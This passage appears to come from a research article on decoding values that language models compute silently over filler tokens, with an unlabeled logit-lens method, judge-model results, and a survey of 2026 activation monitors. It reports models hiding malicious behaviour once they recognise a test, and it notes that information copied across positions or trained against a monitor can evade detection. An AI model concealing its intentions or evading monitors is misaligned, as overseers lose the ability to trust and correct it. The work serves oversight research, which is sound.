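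A spread code would produce the same contrast. For example, one position could record whether the program assigns a value to *x*, another whether it assigns one to *y*, and so on. A single position would then reveal little about the total number of variables. But if every position marks "yes" along the same direction in its vector, the average along that direction is proportional to the total, and a linear probe on the average can read it off. The model would have divided the work among positions, and none would hold an estimate of the total.

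To test whether each position holds an estimate of the number of variables or tracks one particular variable, researchers could compare code samples that have the same number of variables but different variable names. If a position holds an estimate of the count, its score should stay about the same across samples. If it tracks one variable, its score should change when that variable is missing. This test requires a separate score for each position, because an average combines the scores and hides the difference.

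### Decoding hidden values without labels

A probe needs training examples with known answers, so it can find only what its designer thought to look for. Brauer's team developed a method that needs no labels or training.

1. Run the model on a question and save the vectors at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to each vector in the second half of the layers, to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Subtract the average probabilities for the same layer and position across other questions, which removes tokens that are always likely, such as formatting. Keep the 30 tokens that stand out most.
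3. Add up each token's scores over all these layers and positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what number, name or concept the model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

One list begins with the Chinese character for boron. It also contains "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "uranium", along with irrelevant tokens such as "filler". Boron's atomic number is 5 and neptunium's (Np) is 93, so the model was evidently adding those two numbers.

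The table shows how often the hidden value was among the top two tokens of the right kind, or among the judge's top two guesses. When two facts were recalled, both had to be in the top two. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
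| Two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| A letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| A letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

Overall, recovery ranges from 35 to 85% without a judge and from 82 to 94% with Sonnet. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly, and someone running a monitor won't know in advance which those are. For one recalled fact with ten dots, recovery without a judge was 81% on correct answers and 72% on wrong ones.

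Since the judge knows a lot about chemistry and geography, it might do well by guessing. To check this, the team gave it lists from other questions, and Sonnet's recovery of a single fact fell from 93% to 1%. When they kept only the numbers in the lists for two recalled facts, Sonnet's score on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as with no judge, so its advantage came from words such as the names of elements.

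In another control, the team kept the words but replaced the two true numbers with random ones. Sonnet still found both true numbers 39% of the time for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2. The team concludes that the judge selects from candidates in the list and doesn't generate its own. That seems slightly too strong, because in these cases the judge must have worked out the atomic numbers from the names. The names came from the model's vectors, so the judge was still reading information from the model, but this works only when related words reveal the value. The judges added almost nothing on the equations, which use random numbers and meaningless variable names.

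The third step is a form of pooling, and adding positions didn't always improve it. With one recalled fact, the right number ranked first for 66% of questions with ten dots, 57% with fifty and 41% with a hundred. It stayed in the top ten for about 96% of questions at each length. When it wasn't near the top, the top-ranked number was usually the other number in the question or the sum. Longer filler seems to strengthen the signal for every quantity in the calculation, so summing over positions doesn't make the target stand out.

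Subtracting the average raised Sonnet's recovery of both numbers from 74% to 82% when the filler was ten dots. But when the filler was a count to ten, Haiku's top ten guesses included both numbers for only 79% of questions, down from 91%, because the subtraction removed digits that were part of the answer. The method also requires many questions with the same layout, which an auditor looking at one unusual conversation won't have.

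The method only works for values that have a name, such as a number, a city or an element. A goal or an intention to deceive might show up through related words, but Brauer's team didn't test this. The method also misses whatever the logit lens misses. The results show that it can identify a hidden value when there is one, but they don't include a false-alarm rate because every test question involved a hidden value.

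### What redundancy helps and what it hides

When a value occupies many positions, a monitor has more chances to find it. In DeepSeek V3, twelve of 53 filler positions held the first of two atomic numbers. A monitor that reads ten positions at random would include at least one of those twelve 94% of the time. If only one position held the number, the monitor would include it 19% of the time.

However, agreement between positions can make a reading seem more certain than it is. If twelve positions hold copies of the same wrong number, they agree perfectly, and a monitor that counts them as independent evidence will assign very high confidence to a value that was computed only once.

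Redundancy also makes it hard to test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. If a researcher erases a suspicious concept at one position and the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model may have used another copy. Similarly, a safety measure that tries to block a plan by deleting it from the model's vectors would have to find every copy.

Disagreement between positions is also easy to misread. Suppose all 50 filler positions encode a model's plan to refuse a request. A probe that is right 80% of the time at each position, with independent errors, will output "refuse" at about 40 positions and "comply" at about 10. Someone who reads the outputs in order will see about 16 switches and may conclude that the model's plan kept changing. Correlated errors could be even more misleading, because neighbouring positions would be wrong together and look like one clear change of plan.

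When the user supplies the filler, the model processes all the dots together, one layer after another, so the twentieth dot isn't processed later than the tenth. If a probe seems to show a change of intention partway along the row, researchers can vary the filler and see whether the change stays in the same place. They can also apply a second probe, trained on different data, to the same vectors.

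Different readings don't always conflict. In the systems of equations, the top decoded number was the variable the question asks about for 55% of questions. When it wasn't, it was the next value in the same calculation 67% of the time and the final answer another 14%. A monitor that expects one value would treat readings of 79 and 158 as a disagreement, even though the calculation uses both.

### Activation monitors in 2026

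Developers have more reason to want such monitors than they did a year ago. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team explains that it has moved from trying to fully understand neural networks towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

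The Jacobian lens is one of these translation tools. For each layer, Gurnee's team measured how a small change to a vector would affect the model's final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J, and the lens turns a vector h into a score for each word:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same calculation without J. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts the model is generally ready to put into words, whether or not it does so in the current text.

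In one demonstration, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model output only the count, but the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". This resembles filler, since the vectors contain something other than the visible numbers.

In safety tests, the lens found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that didn't appear in the model's output. It also found "fake" and "fictional", which suggested the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the team removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

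When the team suppressed the representations that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is encouraging for monitoring because it suggests that difficult hidden reasoning tends to pass through concepts the lens can detect. But the lens misses most of what a model represents, and the basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

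Natural language autoencoders avoid the single-token limit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe a vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The pair is rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector, but some of its details can be false. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

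Each description covers only one vector, so if no single filler position in Qwen3-235B contains a readable answer, a description of any one position may not include it. Researchers could instead describe the average vector across filler positions, but the autoencoder was trained on individual vectors and might not handle an average well.

Self-assessment, the text-based method that Zhang and colleagues describe, has the advantage of using the model's own attention heads to pool information across positions. The assessment instruction comes after the conversation and reuses its KV cache, so the model can attend to every earlier position, including any filler. However, the published results concern misuse by users and don't show whether a model can report what it computed over filler tokens.

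Whatever the method, training a model against a monitor could teach the model to store the same information in a form the monitor doesn't detect.
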